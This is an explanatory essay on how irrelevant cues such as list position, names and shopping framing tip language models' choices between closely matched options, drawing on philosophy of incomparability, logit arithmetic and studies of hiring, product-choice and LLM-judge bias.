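# Salience as a tiebreaker in language model decisions

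## What it means for two options to be equally defensible

A large language model is a program that continues a text, called the prompt, one piece at a time. People use these models to make or advise on choices, such as which applicant to interview, which product to buy, or which of two answers is better. Often the options are so close, or good in such different ways, that either is defensible. The model still picks one, and something unrelated to their merit, such as the order in which they are listed, can determine which.

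*Monocultural Biases* (2026), a study of hiring by language models, includes a typical prompt in which the City of Austin wants a project risk management director who knows water resources and sewer systems. One candidate, Dawn Behrens, is a chief engineer with a computer science degree from 1996, and her skills include leadership and AutoCAD. The other, Jacob Schultz, is a senior project engineer with a mechanical engineering degree from 1999, and his skills include project planning and manufacturing operations. Both list project management and engineering management. Suppose the model shortlists Behrens, who comes first, and when a recruiter asks why, it says that she has the more senior title and lists leadership. The recruiter would find that sensible, as they would if the model had shortlisted Schultz and cited his engineering degree and planning experience.

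Her place at the top of the list may have mattered more than either reason. A preference for an option because of its place in a list is called position bias. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* found that most models substantially favour the candidate the prompt lists first. But all four models in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) selected the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second, and *Fragile Preferences* (2025) found that models favoured the first option when the options were good and later ones when they were poor.

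### Four situations that look alike

"Either would do" can describe at least four situations. One is an exact tie, in which the options are equally good by the standards that ought to govern the decision. Edna Ullmann-Margalit's *Opting* gives the example of a bowl of candies that look identical to you, from which you may take only one. Real job applicants hardly ever tie exactly, but an experimenter can create a tie by putting different names on two copies of the same resume.

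A near-tie has a right answer. If two applicants are otherwise equal but one has an extra month of experience, that applicant is slightly better. A careful reader could find this out, but choosing the other applicant would hardly hurt the employer.

Two applicants can look just as evenly matched when the recruiter is uncertain which is better, and the choice may then matter far more. One might be much better than the other, but the resumes don't show which. A phone call to a former employer could settle it.

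With incomparable options the phone call does not help. Neither option is better, yet they are not exactly equal either, because they are good in different ways and nothing fixes how much of one makes up for how much of the other. Behrens and Schultz may well be such a pair. (Philosophers disagree about the word. Some reserve "incomparable" for options between which no comparison holds at all; here it covers every pair of which neither is better and which are not equal.)

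The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held that reasons normally support several of the options a person faces, and none of them more than the others. He called this "the basic belief", as Jason Bridges (2023) recounts in *Beyond 'Rationalism'*. If Raz is right, choices that merit doesn't settle are ordinary, and a bias that operates only in those choices can still affect many decisions.

### The small-improvement test

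If two options are equal, slightly improving one must make it the better option, whereas incomparable options can remain incomparable after a slight improvement. The philosopher Ruth Chang uses this as a test in *Hard Choices*, with dessert as the example. You taste a lemon sorbet and an apple pie, and neither tastes better to you. You then improve the pie with a dollop of whipped cream. If it still tastes no better to you than the sorbet, the original two were not equally tasty.

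The same steps work for the applicants:

1. Behrens is neither better nor worse than Schultz for this job.
2. Behrens with a certificate in water treatment is better than Behrens without it.
3. Behrens with the certificate is still not better than Schultz.
4. So Behrens and Schultz were not equally good to begin with.

The last step relies on the principle that if two things are equally good, either can replace the other in any comparison. If Schultz were exactly as good as Behrens, anything better than Behrens would also be better than Schultz, and the certificate would have settled the choice.

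Chang adds that the improvement must be big enough to notice, so it has to exceed your margin of error. It must also be an improvement in the respect that the choice is about. Some versions of the argument add a dollar or a beach holiday to one option, which may have nothing to do with how the two options compared. The second condition matters for models because moving Behrens to the top of the list does not make Behrens a better option. If the move changes the answer, the test has not shown that the options were tied.

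One objection is that a failed test may show only that the judge is unsure. Suppose the recruiter thinks Schultz's true advantage over Behrens lies somewhere between −10 and +10 points, with every value equally likely, and the certificate is worth 1 point. Behrens with the certificate is then the better applicant with a probability of 11/20, or 55%. The recruiter will still decline to say who is better, just as she did before, even though there is a fact about who is better. Her behavior is the same as that of someone facing incomparable options.

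The recruiter's choice should change, though, even if her verdict stays the same. Behrens with the certificate is 1 point ahead on average, so a recruiter who goes by expected quality should now choose Behrens every time. If the options really are incomparable, there is no such average, and she can still choose either candidate despite the certificate.

Chang replies that ignorance does not plausibly explain some cases. You are the authority on what tastes better to you right now, and no missing fact about the sorbet would settle it. For weightier matters, Chang requires only practical certainty rather than knowledge, meaning enough confidence to act on given the stakes. You can be sure enough that you switched off the kitchen lights to carry on to work, but the same confidence would not be enough if you were wondering whether you had left a baby in the car. This reply is persuasive about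 desserts but less so about hiring, where nobody has special authority over who will do the job better and "I can't tell" is usually a fair description.

John Broome's objection is different. In *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, he argues that "better" is vague in the way that "redder" is. Suppose a reddish orange is compared with a range of colours running from pure red to bluish purple. The colours at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end are definitely not. For some colours in the middle, it is indeterminate whether they are redder, and looking more closely wouldn't help because there is no hidden fact to find. On this account, Behrens and Schultz are in the borderline zone of "better for the job", and a small improvement to one of them doesn't decide between them because it leaves them in that zone.

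Chang has granted that the small-improvement argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but argues against vagueness on other grounds. One is that if it were merely indeterminate how the options compare, it would always be rational to choose arbitrarily, which does not fit how hard it is to choose between careers or places to live. Chang instead proposes a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, called being "on a par", in which the options really do differ in value but the difference favours neither.

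Broome's best argument for vagueness concerns a sequence of choices, and it also applies to hiring. On Monday a model compares Schultz with Behrens, who holds a certificate, and shortlists Schultz. On Tuesday the certificate has lapsed, and the model shortlists Behrens. Neither answer looks wrong, since neither passes over a definitely better applicant. But the office has now shortlisted a less qualified Behrens than the one it rejected.

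If the two applicants are incomparable in a way that goes beyond vagueness, it is hard to say that either decision was a mistake. But if "better" is merely vague, one of the decisions was a mistake, although nobody can say which. We can treat the vague word as a bundle of precise versions, each of which draws the line in a definite place. On every version, either Behrens with the certificate is better than Schultz, or Schultz is better than Behrens without it.

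Broome notes that people have some protection against this because intentions tend to persist, so someone who decided on Schultz on Monday is likely to stay with Schultz. A model that gets each comparison in a fresh prompt, with no record of the last one, doesn't have that protection.

### Buridan's ass, picking and choosing

Philosophers have long asked how anyone can act when reasons balance. The standard example is Buridan's ass, which stands midway between two identical piles of hay, finds no reason to prefer either and starves. The ass is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, but al-Ghazali had already posed the puzzle with a hungry man and two identical dates. Leibniz concluded, in a line Ullmann-Margalit quotes, that "In things which are absolutely indifferent there can be no choice". Broome, by contrast, holds that an ass that starves has failed to be rational,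 because rationality forbids taking an option you believe you ought not to take but does not require a reason for choosing one pile over the other.

Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser gave the distinction its usual names in "Picking and Choosing", published in the *Social Research* issue *Rationality, Choice, and Morality* (1977). They complained that formal theories of choice use indifference to complete the ranking of options and give no further account of it. As Cass Sunstein summarises their view in *Picking vs. Choosing*, we choose when differences in our preferences determine what we take, and we pick when our preferences are symmetrical and we take something anyway.

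A choice is a pick when the reasons for each option balance, which can happen even in serious matters. The options can still differ. Richard Pettigrew, reviewing the essay collection *Normal Rationality*, points out that picking is common because the differences between options are often unknown to us or irrelevant to their value.

A person facing equally defensible options still has to choose one. Pettigrew reports Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's view that people do this by making a second-order decision, a decision about how to decide. A shopper facing a shelf of near-identical soup cans might decide to always take the left-hand one, which saves effort. She does this because the cans are all the same to her, so even a long record of left-hand choices would not show that she prefers those cans. Economists who infer preferences from behaviour would wrongly conclude that she does.

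A model that keeps naming the first of two equal applicants resembles the shopper in this respect, and the record alone does not show that it rates first-listed people more highly. But the shopper adopted her rule for a reason, whereas a position bias is a by-product of how the model learned. Applicants also have a stake in the result, unlike soup cans. This is partly why the law presumes innocence. When the evidence balances, a fixed and public rule decides the case, because it would be unjust to let each judge settle it on some irrelevant detail. If a hiring system lists people alphabetically and the model favours names near the top, Behrens has an advantage over Schultz in every close comparison for as long as both keep applying.

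"Picking" may not be the right word for choosing between incomparable options. Chang keeps it for exact equality, where a rational agent has concluded that the options are equal and acts on that conclusion by taking either. Where no comparison holds at all, Chang says that we "plump", which means selecting with less guidance from reason than in picking. The distinction makes little practical difference for a model's output, because in both cases the merits don't settle the answer and some other cause does.

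### Cues and salience

Here, a cue is a feature of the prompt, or of how an option appears in it, that should not affect the decision. Position is the standard example. Names are another, as in the Austin prompt, where the researchers had altered the second profile to signal an older white man. Pronouns can also be cues. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* found that putting "he/him" or "she/her" next to a candidate's name slightly raised the odds of selection.

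Salience is how strongly a feature influences a decision, whether or not it is relevant. A relevant feature can be highly salient, as a required licence should be, and an irrelevant cue may have hardly any salience. Saying that a cue tipped a choice because it was salient is circular if the only evidence of its salience is that it tipped the choice. The explanation needs a separate measure of the cue's strength, such as its effect on other pairs of options.

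The definition of a cue depends on the words "should not", and it is not always obvious when they apply. A detail in a prompt may be fair evidence of what the user wants. Suppose a woman asks for help choosing between two equally good summer camps for her son, one for music and one for sailing. It is probably useful to know that he plays the violin, but not that she is writing from a café called The Violin. The order of the options can also be informative. If the recruiter's software sorts applicants by an earlier interview score, first place is evidence of quality, and it is reasonable for a model to give it some weight.

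A salient feature, such as an option's position, carries information about the options' merits or the user's wishes if it would have been different had those been different. Experimenters prevent this by varying the feature independently of both. *Can AI Judge You?* compared each pair of resumes in both orders, and groups of four in all 24 possible orders, so that position carried no information about the applicants.

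A feature can also be informative but irrelevant because the standards for the decision exclude it. *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) puts a model in the role of a recruiter and estimates how much weight it gives each attribute of a candidate. The paper found that the model's scores varied with perceived gender, ethnicity and educational background, and suggests that the model infers competence from demographic details. Even if some of these inferences were statistically sound, gender would still be irrelevant for an employer who has ruled it out as a criterion. Position in a shuffled list is easier to study because it carries no information about the options, so researchers can treat it as irrelevant without arguing about what the standards exclude.

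### From scores to an answer

At each step, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. A higher score makes a token more likely to come next. When the prompt asks for "first" or "second", the answer depends mostly on the scores of those two tokens. The score gap is the difference between these two scores before anyone adds a cue.

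A logit measures how well a word continues the text, which depends only partly on the applicant's merit. A close choice, in which the decider's own scores for the options are nearly equal, is therefore different from a tie. A model may have a wide score gap between two identical resumes, or a narrow one between an excellent applicant and a poor one it has misread. A model can also write out a mark for each resume, but this is a separate output and may not match its pick. *Can AI Judge You?* observed models changing a resume's mark without changing the shortlist recommendation.

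Software then turns the scores into an answer in one of two ways. It can always take the top-scored token, which practitioners call greedy decoding. Or it can sample, which amounts to drawing at random with better odds for higher scores. A setting named temperature controls how much better. With only two possible answers, a score gap g in favour of "first" and a temperature T, the rule is

P(first) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

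With a gap of 0.2, a very slight lean, the model answers "first" about 55% of the time at a temperature of 1, 60% at 0.5, and 88% at 0.1. Greedy decoding always gives "first". An operator who lowers the temperature to get consistent answers therefore also turns a slight lean into a fixed rule. A cue that shifts the gap only slightly can then reverse the answer completely if it moves the gap past zero.

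A person facing a tie can flip a coin. Sampling approximates a coin flip only when the two options' logits are nearly equal, and greedy decoding never does. Logits are rarely exactly equal, and when they are, the software still picks one answer by a fixed convention.

The model may also make its decision before it writes the word that announces it. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) used a prompt that asks for a justification of one or two sentences and then the verdict. By the time the model reaches the verdict, its justification is part of the text it is continuing. If that justification praised Behrens, the gap between the two options at the verdict will usually be wide, and the close choice came earlier, at the first word that favored her.

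Prompts also differ in the answers they allow. The Austin prompt instructs the model to respond with the applicant's name only. This is a forced choice, meaning the model cannot answer "equal" or "cannot say". The resume-screening prompt allows "first", "second" or "ABSTAIN", and instructs the model to abstain if the two resumes are "equally qualified". Read literally, that instruction covers only exact ties. A model that could not tell which applicant was better, or that judged that their strengths could not be compared, would still have to choose one.

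## How a small push decides a close choice

The rule that turns a score gap into a probability also describes what a cue does to a forced choice. Call Behrens A and Schultz B, treat each name as a single token, and write d for the score gap in Behrens's favour. Now add a cue that favours her, such as first place in the list. The push, b, is the amount by which the cue changes the gap. The gap becomes d + b, so at temperature T the chance that the model names Behrens is

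P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(d + b)/T))

Economists use the same formula for people's choices, and *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that the match is exact. In the economists' version, each option has a fixed value plus random noise, and the person picks the option with the higher total. Sampling from a model is equivalent to adding noise to each logit and picking the highest, with the temperature setting the size of the noise. But economists have to infer a person's values from her choices, whereas anyone can read the logits of a model whose weights are public.

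### Why bias looks larger in close choices

Suppose the push is 0.5 and the temperature is 1. The chance that the model shortlists Behrens then changes like this:

| Score gap d | P(A) without the cue | P(A) with the cue | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 62.2% | 12.2 |
| 1 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 8.7 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 4.3 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.6% | 0.3 |

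The push is the same in every row, but it raises the probability by 12 percentage points when the gap is zero and by less than 2 when the gap is 3, because a probability already close to 100% can't rise much further.

A researcher who sorted many pairs of applicants by how close they were would therefore find a strong position bias among the close pairs and almost none among the rest. The model in the table gives the first position the same weight in both groups, so this pattern would not show that the model uses position only when neither applicant is clearly better.

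The bias is worse in the lopsided choice than in the close one if we instead measure it as the fraction of Schultz's chance that the cue removes. When the gap is zero, the cue cuts his chance from 50% to 38%, a loss of about a quarter. When the gap is 3, it cuts his chance from 4.7% to 2.9%, a loss of more than a third.

The push adds b/T to the log-odds of every choice (the logarithm of P(A)/P(B)), and only on that scale is its size the same everywhere. Memory researchers face the same problem. *Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* explains that a difference in size between two effects can appear or vanish when researchers transform the scale of measurement, so it advises caution with percentages of correct answers. To test whether a model gives a cue more weight when it is unsure, researchers have to compare logits or log-odds, because percentages would show a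 larger effect in close choices even if the weight stayed the same.

Lowering the temperature increases the effect of a push on a tied choice. At a temperature of 0.1, the same push of 0.5 raises the favored option's probability from 50% to 99.3% when there is no gap. With a gap of 3, the leading option stays at practically 100% with or without the cue.

### When the top score always wins

Under greedy decoding, the sign of the gap determines the answer. The gap is d + b if the cue is on Behrens and d − b if it is on Schultz. When d is between −b and b, these have opposite signs, so the model picks whichever applicant has the cue. With a push of b = 0.5, moving the cue from one applicant to the other changes the answer if d is 0.4, but not if d is 0.6.

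Suppose that across many pairs the gaps follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 2. About 20% of them lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and moving the cue reverses those decisions. Adding a cue on Behrens where there was none would reverse about 10%, because it can change the answer only where Schultz was narrowly ahead.

These percentages depend on which pairs the tester picked. The same push flips 68% of the choices if the standard deviation of the gaps is 0.5, but 10% if it is 4. Two studies could report very different flip rates for the same model and cue because one used more evenly matched applicants.

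Buchanan and Foster asked models to choose between two investment portfolios, each described by its expected return and risk, and showed every pair in both orders. In seven models with public weights, position decided none of the choices in which one portfolio was better on both counts, 14% of those that traded return against risk, and 42% of those designed to be equally attractive. A position bias that is equally strong in every choice is enough to produce such a rise.

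### Three accounts of what a cue does

The formula describes how a change in the gap affects the answer, but not how a cue changes the gap. The simplest account is that the cue adds the same push whatever the options are.

Buchanan and Foster account for the effect of position in their estimates. Suppose the model scores the portfolio in the first slot 1.5 higher than the one in the second. After the two are swapped, it scores the portfolio now in the first slot 0.5 lower than the other. Half the sum of the two gaps (1.5 and −0.5) is 0.5, which is the push from the slot. Half their difference is 1, which is how much the model prefers the portfolio that was originally first, based on its contents.

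They also checked whether the push was constant by sorting the pairs into three groups by difficulty. In Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, the push averaged about 0.56 and differed by only 0.07 between the groups. In Google's Gemma 2, it averaged 0.79 and differed by 0.90. A fixed push therefore describes some models well, but in others the average combines quite different pushes.

#### Reweighting what stands out

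A cue could instead change how much each feature of the options counts. This is the idea behind salience theory, which *Salience and Consumer Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2013) illustrates with two bottles of wine. In a shop, a French syrah costs $20 and an Australian shiraz costs $10. You think the syrah is about 50% better, but it costs twice as much, so you buy the shiraz. At a restaurant, the same syrah costs $60 and the shiraz $50. You still think the syrah is about 50% better, and it now costs only 20% more, so you order it.

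The difference in price is $10 both times, but it stands out more in the shop. One formula for salience in the paper is

salience = |a − m| / (a + m)

where a is the option's own price or quality and m is the average across the options. For the syrah in the shop, the salience of price is 5/35, or 0.14. In the restaurant it is 5/115, or 0.04. The salience of its quality is 0.09 in both places, so price stands out in the shop and quality in the restaurant.

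The buyer then gives extra weight to whatever stands out. In the theory, a number δ between 0 and 1 measures how well the buyer resists this, with 1 meaning no distortion. The salient feature gets a weight of 2/(1 + δ) and the other gets 2δ/(1 + δ). Suppose the buyer values the syrah's extra quality at exactly $10, so the wines are tied, and δ is 0.8. The weights are then 1.11 and 0.89, which makes the syrah come out $2.20 worse than the shiraz in the shop and $2.20 better in the restaurant.

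Bordalo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If all the options are equally good when valued without distortion, the buyer chooses the one with the highest ratio of quality to price, unless all the ratios are equal. Their theory is therefore partly about how people break ties. Raising both prices by $40 can reverse the result.

Unlike a fixed push, reweighting cannot favour either of two identical options, because they score the same under any weights. Position bias does affect choices between identical options, so it can't work by reweighting alone. When Buchanan and Foster offered OpenAI's GPT-4o the same portfolio as both A and B, it put more than 99% of the probability on one of them, on average. Llama 3.1 8B came much closer to an even split, at about 58% to 42%.

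#### Taking the problem for a different one

In the third account, a cue changes what kind of problem the decider thinks it is facing. *A Cognitive Theory of Reasoning and Choice* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2026) compares this to reading. People read the same ambiguous mark as an A in the middle of "CAT" and as an H in the middle of "THE". They recognize the word from the letters around the mark, and use the word to identify the mark.

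Their main example is a jar of jam. In a plain jar on a supermarket shelf, it looks like a "buying" problem, and the shopper thinks mostly about price. In a fancy jar on a wooden tasting board, it looks like a "consuming" problem, and she thinks mostly about taste. The theory works in two steps:

1. The shopper matches the situation to a category of past decisions. She favours a category whose usual setting resembles this one, and one she has used often or recently.
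2. The category tells her what to attend to. In "buying", price counts fully and quality only in part. In "consuming", it is the other way round.

How she frames the choice can change her decision without any change in the jam or her tastes. Suppose the jam is worth $6 to her and costs $5, and that whichever feature she neglects counts for half. If she thinks of the choice as "buying", she neglects the jam's value, so it scores 3 − 5 = −2 and she leaves it. If she thinks of it as "consuming", she neglects the price, so the jam scores 6 − 2.5 = 3.5 and she buys it.

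If the setting runs from 0 (a supermarket) to 1 (her own kitchen), and she has used both categories equally often, she switches category abruptly at 0.5. A tasting board that moves the setting from 0.45 to 0.55 changes her decision, but one that moves it from 0.1 to 0.4 does not. If she has spent years worrying about prices, the setting has to be much more like a kitchen before she stops focusing on the cost.

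The paper also has a noisy version, in which the chance of using a category follows the same kind of formula as a model's choice between two tokens. The close choice is then between two ways of seeing the problem, and a cue can tip it even if her decision about the jam isn't close under either view.

A feature that becomes salient can move the shopper into a category where that feature matters. In the paper's example, a public scare about a few contaminated jars makes quality stand out, which favours "consuming".

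There is evidence that people's thinking jumps in this way. Bordalo, Conlon and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use Statistics*, gave people one probability problem in two versions. In one version, a computer has a 25% chance of picking urn A and a 75% chance of picking urn B, and it draws a green ball from the urn it picks. Green balls make up 80% of A and 20% of B, and the question is how likely it is that the ball came from A. In the other, 25% of a city's taxis are green and the rest are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says the taxi in an accident was green.

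The correct answer to both versions is 57%, but few people gave it. With the urns, many answered 25%, 50% or 80%. With the taxis, far more people answered about 80%, and the cluster at 50% almost disappeared. When the same people answered both versions, much of the change came from people who switched from 25% to 80%. A small push on everyone's estimate would have moved the clusters themselves instead of moving people between them.

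### The product-choice experiment

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) tests whether language models behave as the jam theory predicts. Shleifer also co-authored the theory. The paper gives 12 models a benchmark of about 140,000 choices between a standard product and a better, more expensive one. One choice is between a basic battery-powered toothbrush for $7.99 and a rechargeable one for $24.99.

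The researchers used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to invent 100 products and write five versions of each, from budget to luxury. Every question pairs two neighbouring versions, and every pair appears in both orders. A shopper describes the situation, asks which option to choose, and tells the model to answer only "A" or "B".

Some prompts begin with nothing more than "I need a chef's knife". Others add one of five pairs of cues. In each pair, one cue makes the purchase sound like a pleasure, which the paper calls hedonic, and the other makes it sound like a practical task, which it calls functional:

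| What the cue is about | Pleasure version | Practical version |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for shopping | Curiosity, or a possible upgrade | The old knife has worn down |
| Where the shopper is looking | A curated shop with staff picks | A comparison page sorted by price |
| How the shopper will pay | A birthday gift card | An ordinary checking account |
| Justification | A treat after a demanding project | An ordinary purchase |
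| What the shopper is thinking about | What the knife will be like to use | How to complete the purchase |

#### What the cues changed

All 12 models chose the premium product more often with the pleasure cues than with the practical ones, on average more than twice as often. The "treat" justification had the largest effect, raising the rate of premium choices by 248% relative to its practical counterpart, and the gift card had the smallest, at 36%.

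Without any cue, the models already leaned towards the premium product, and the practical cues shifted their choices on average 2.8 times as far as the pleasure cues did. A shopper who calls a purchase ordinary therefore changes the advice more than one who calls it a treat.

People also choose the premium product more often when a purchase feels like a pleasure, so the models resemble people on this measure. But a fixed push towards the premium product would have the same result. To distinguish between these explanations, Sun and colleagues had to find out whether the cues changed how much weight the models gave to price and quality.

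The researchers raised the premium product's price in ten steps, up to double, without changing its description. Separately, they varied its described quality in five steps at a constant price. For each kind of cue, they measured how much the score gap changed as price or quality changed. A fixed push would raise or lower the gap by the same amount at every price, so a price rise would have the same effect with either cue. If a pleasure cue shifts weight from price to quality, the model should respond less to price and more to quality.

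Only 26% of the combinations of model and cue did both. About 25% would have fitted the prediction by chance if each response had been equally likely to go up or down, independently of the other. The test covered ten models, because logits are not available for GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The results weren't random, though. Only 12% went the wrong way on both price and quality. In the remaining 62%, the models became more sensitive to both features or less sensitive to both. Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B, for example, responded more to both price and quality when the shopper was thinking about using the product, but less to both when considering an upgrade. That is closer to a change in the model's overall sensitivity than to a shift of weight from one feature to the other.

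The test may be a little too strict, because it requires the response to quality to rise. A cue that halved the weight on price and cut the weight on quality by a tenth would fail, even though it would still tilt the model towards quality. Some of the 62% may be cases like this. But the jam theory predicts that the two weights move in opposite directions, and in these models they mostly didn't.

Under both kinds of cue, every model chose the premium product less often as its relative price rose and more often as its relative quality rose, so the choices were not haphazard. On average, doubling the price ratio cut the premium product's share by 15 percentage points, and doubling the quality ratio raised it by 44.

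#### Signs that models sort problems into kinds

The theory's other step, choosing a category, matched the results better. Sun and colleagues put eight example questions about other products before a question that had no cue of its own. The examples carried cues but no answers, so the models had no earlier choices to copy. The models chose the premium product 49% of the time when all eight examples had practical cues and 74% of the time when all eight had pleasure cues. Recent experience had shifted their choices, as the theory predicts for people.

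Cues also had the most effect on products that could be either practical or for pleasure. They had less effect on plainly practical products, such as dish soap and measuring tape, and on products mostly for pleasure, such as watercolor paints and greeting cards. But the paper measures this effect in choice rates. If models already strongly favour one option for dish soap, a push of the same strength would change the choice rate less there.

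The most important result for the fixed-push account avoids this problem. The researchers used the size of the score gap without any cue as a measure of the model's certainty. They compared it with how much the gap changed between a pleasure cue and a practical one. The more certain the model was initially, the less the cues moved its scores. The paper's text describes this as an effect on choice rates, but the graph is informative because it plots logits.

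A fixed push adds the same amount to the logits whether the starting gap is 0 or 3. Its effect on choice rates would still shrink at large gaps, as it did with Behrens and Schultz, because choice rates can't exceed 100%. Logits have no upper limit, so if the effect on logits shrinks too, the push itself is smaller when the model is more certain. Sun and colleagues likewise say the pattern is hard to reconcile with a fixed shift.

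Sun and colleagues suggest that a cue gives a model more information when the model is uncertain about the type of purchase. The graph doesn't establish that explanation, because the certain and uncertain choices involve different products, which may differ in other ways. The researchers also accept that other theories could predict the same behaviour. Later experiments vary uncertainty more directly, using the order of the options or an irrelevant number.

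#### Larger models and more reasoning

Neither larger models nor longer reasoning reliably reduced sensitivity to cues. Both should have helped if cues affected models because the models lacked the capacity to think a choice through. The two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive to cues than the two smaller ones, but Gemma 3 27B was about three times as sensitive as Gemma 3 4B. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the two commercial frontier models in the study, were on average more sensitive than Qwen 3 32B.

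Letting the four Qwen models reason before they answered didn't reduce the effect either, and significantly increased it in two of them. Reasoning also made the weights on price and quality move as the theory predicts in all four models, but only with the cue that explicitly describes what the shopper is thinking about.

Results for position bias are mixed. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models were less biased on multiple-choice tests, and that adding "Let's think step by step" reduced the bias in almost every model. But in Buchanan and Foster's portfolio task, reasoning raised the position term from 0.17 to 2.63 in Llama 3.1 8B and reversed its direction in Qwen 3 8B.

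One likely reason for the difference is that a multiple-choice question has a right answer. Reasoning can find it, which widens the gap until position no longer matters. More thought cannot settle whether a $24.99 toothbrush is worth the extra $17 to someone who hasn't said what they want. (The figure of 2.63 may also exaggerate the change, because written reasoning tends to leave the final scores further apart, and a larger push need not decide more choices when the gaps are larger too.)

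### Are the cues evidence of what the shopper wants?

One could reasonably object to calling these shifts a bias, because a detail about the shopper may be fair evidence, like the son's violin playing in the choice of summer camp. Someone who wants a treat may be better off with the nicer knife.

Some of the cues clearly contain instructions that should affect the decision. According to the paper's appendix, cues never mention price or quality, but the practical version of the first cue includes a request for a solid replacement "without overpaying". One of the shopping pages is sorted by price, and the other has notes on quality. A request not to overpay is an instruction, and a model that recommended the cheaper knife would be following it.

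The sizes of the effects fit this objection too. The gift card had the smallest effect, and it reveals least about what the shopper wants, especially as the prompt says they can keep any unspent amount. Even the eight example questions might be evidence of the shopper's preferences, since someone who has just asked about eight treats may well want another. Sun and colleagues themselves suggest that models may be inferring the user's preferences from context, and that this could explain why the frontier models were the most sensitive.

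Responding to evidence can also look exactly like a fixed push. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, says that

log-odds after the evidence = log-odds before + log of the likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one possibility than under the other. Suppose an adviser thinks it is 50% likely that a shopper would prefer the better knife, and that people who would prefer it are 1.65 times as likely to mention a gift card as those who wouldn't. If the shopper mentions one, the probability rises to 62%. If the adviser had started at 95.3%, it would rise to 97.1%. A push of 0.5, the natural logarithm of 1.65, produces the same changes in the choice between Behrens and Schultz. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) models the effect of examples in a prompt with the same equation.

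A constant push can therefore be reasonable, as long as its size matches the evidence the cue provides. A name's position in a shuffled list provides no evidence, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the push should be zero. The right push for a gift card depends on how shoppers with gift cards differ from other shoppers.

However, models don't always combine evidence as Bayes' rule requires. In *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, Kawada and Kellis (2026) studied how models respond to a proposed answer from an outside source, such as a calculator. They found that the new log-odds were roughly a fraction of the old ones plus a push towards the proposed answer. That fraction was between 0.20 and 0.65 on arithmetic problems, whereas under Bayes' rule it would be 1.

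Models are easier to sway when they discount their original preference for an answer. Suppose a model favours the right answer by a gap of 3, and a faulty calculator pushes the other way by 1.5. By Bayes' rule, the right answer should still be ahead by 1.5. But if the model keeps only 40% of its original lead, the gap falls to 1.2 before the push and to −0.3 after it, so the model gives the wrong answer under greedy decoding.

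If each shopping cue shrank the original gap by the same proportion, the shrinkage would cancel out when the researchers subtracted the result for the practical cue from the result for the pleasure cue. It therefore wouldn't explain why the cues moved the scores less when the model was certain.

That finding doesn't show that the models were unreasonable, either. Knowing that a purchase is a treat may help a lot in choosing a fountain pen for someone but very little in choosing a dish soap. If so, a sensible adviser would also give the cue less weight for some products than for others.

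A cleaner experiment would have the shopper state what matters before the cue appears, for example that they need the cheapest knife that will last five years. The gift card would then add almost no information about the shopper's wishes, and any effect it still had would be hard to defend.

Even then, the verdict would depend on what the adviser is for. Earlier studies that Sun and colleagues cite found that people spend gift cards differently from their own money. A model meant to predict what a shopper will buy should take this into account, but one meant to recommend the better buy has less reason to, because the shopper keeps whatever they don't spend.

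## Whether cues weigh more when the model is unsure

Even if position adds only a fixed amount to an option's score, it will decide more choices when the options are close. But that amount may also grow when the model has little other basis for choosing. An operator could measure a fixed amount once and subtract it from every score, but could not do that with an amount that grows with the model's uncertainty.

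Several papers report that bias rises with uncertainty. Most of them measured it in a way that doesn't tell these two explanations apart.

### Close answers and the order of presentation

The first large body of evidence came from model judges, which are language models that compare other models' answers. In *Judging the Judges*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran 15 judges on two benchmarks, showed each pair of answers in both orders, and collected more than 150,000 judgments. They used two measures of position bias that later papers adopted.

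Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the judge prefers the same answer in both orders. Preference fairness describes which way the other pairs lean, from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the second. The published formula multiplies counts by rates and then rescales the result, but with two options and no ties it reduces to a subtraction:

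preference fairness = share of pairs where second place won both times − share where first place won both times

Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs of answers in both orders. It is consistent on 80, picks whichever answer comes second on 15, and picks whichever comes first on 5. Its position consistency is 0.80 and its preference fairness is 0.10. The name "preference fairness" is confusing because 0 is the fairest score. A judge can also score 0 while being inconsistent on half the pairs, as long as it favors the first and second positions equally often.

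Position consistency on the first benchmark, MTBench, ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Random variation alone does not explain the inconsistency, because most judges nearly always repeated their verdict when given an identical prompt.

Shi and colleagues also found that judges were least consistent when the two answers were close in quality. However, they inferred quality from the judge's own verdicts, which builds part of this link into the measure. They calculated how often one model's answers beat another's, counted each inconsistent pair as a tie, and took the distance of this win rate from 50% as the quality gap. A judge that always picked the first answer would produce a gap of zero, even if one model's answers were far better. The gap can't exceed half the share of pairs the judge decides consistently, so a judge that is consistent on 40%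 of pairs can show a gap of at most 20 points.

*OSCAR* (2026) derives a related problem with averaging a judge's verdicts over the two orders. It assumes that the log-odds of a verdict equal the quality difference times the judge's sensitivity, plus a constant for position. Averaging then makes the judge look neutral between equal answers, but also less sensitive to quality than it is. Near a tie, the apparent sensitivity is the true sensitivity times 1 − D², where D is the difference between the judge's chances of picking the first and the second of two equal answers. If those chances are 80% and 20%, D is 0.6 and the judge looks only 64% as sensitive as it is. Judges with a strong position bias would therefore look unsure, even if they distinguish good answers from bad ones as well as other judges do.

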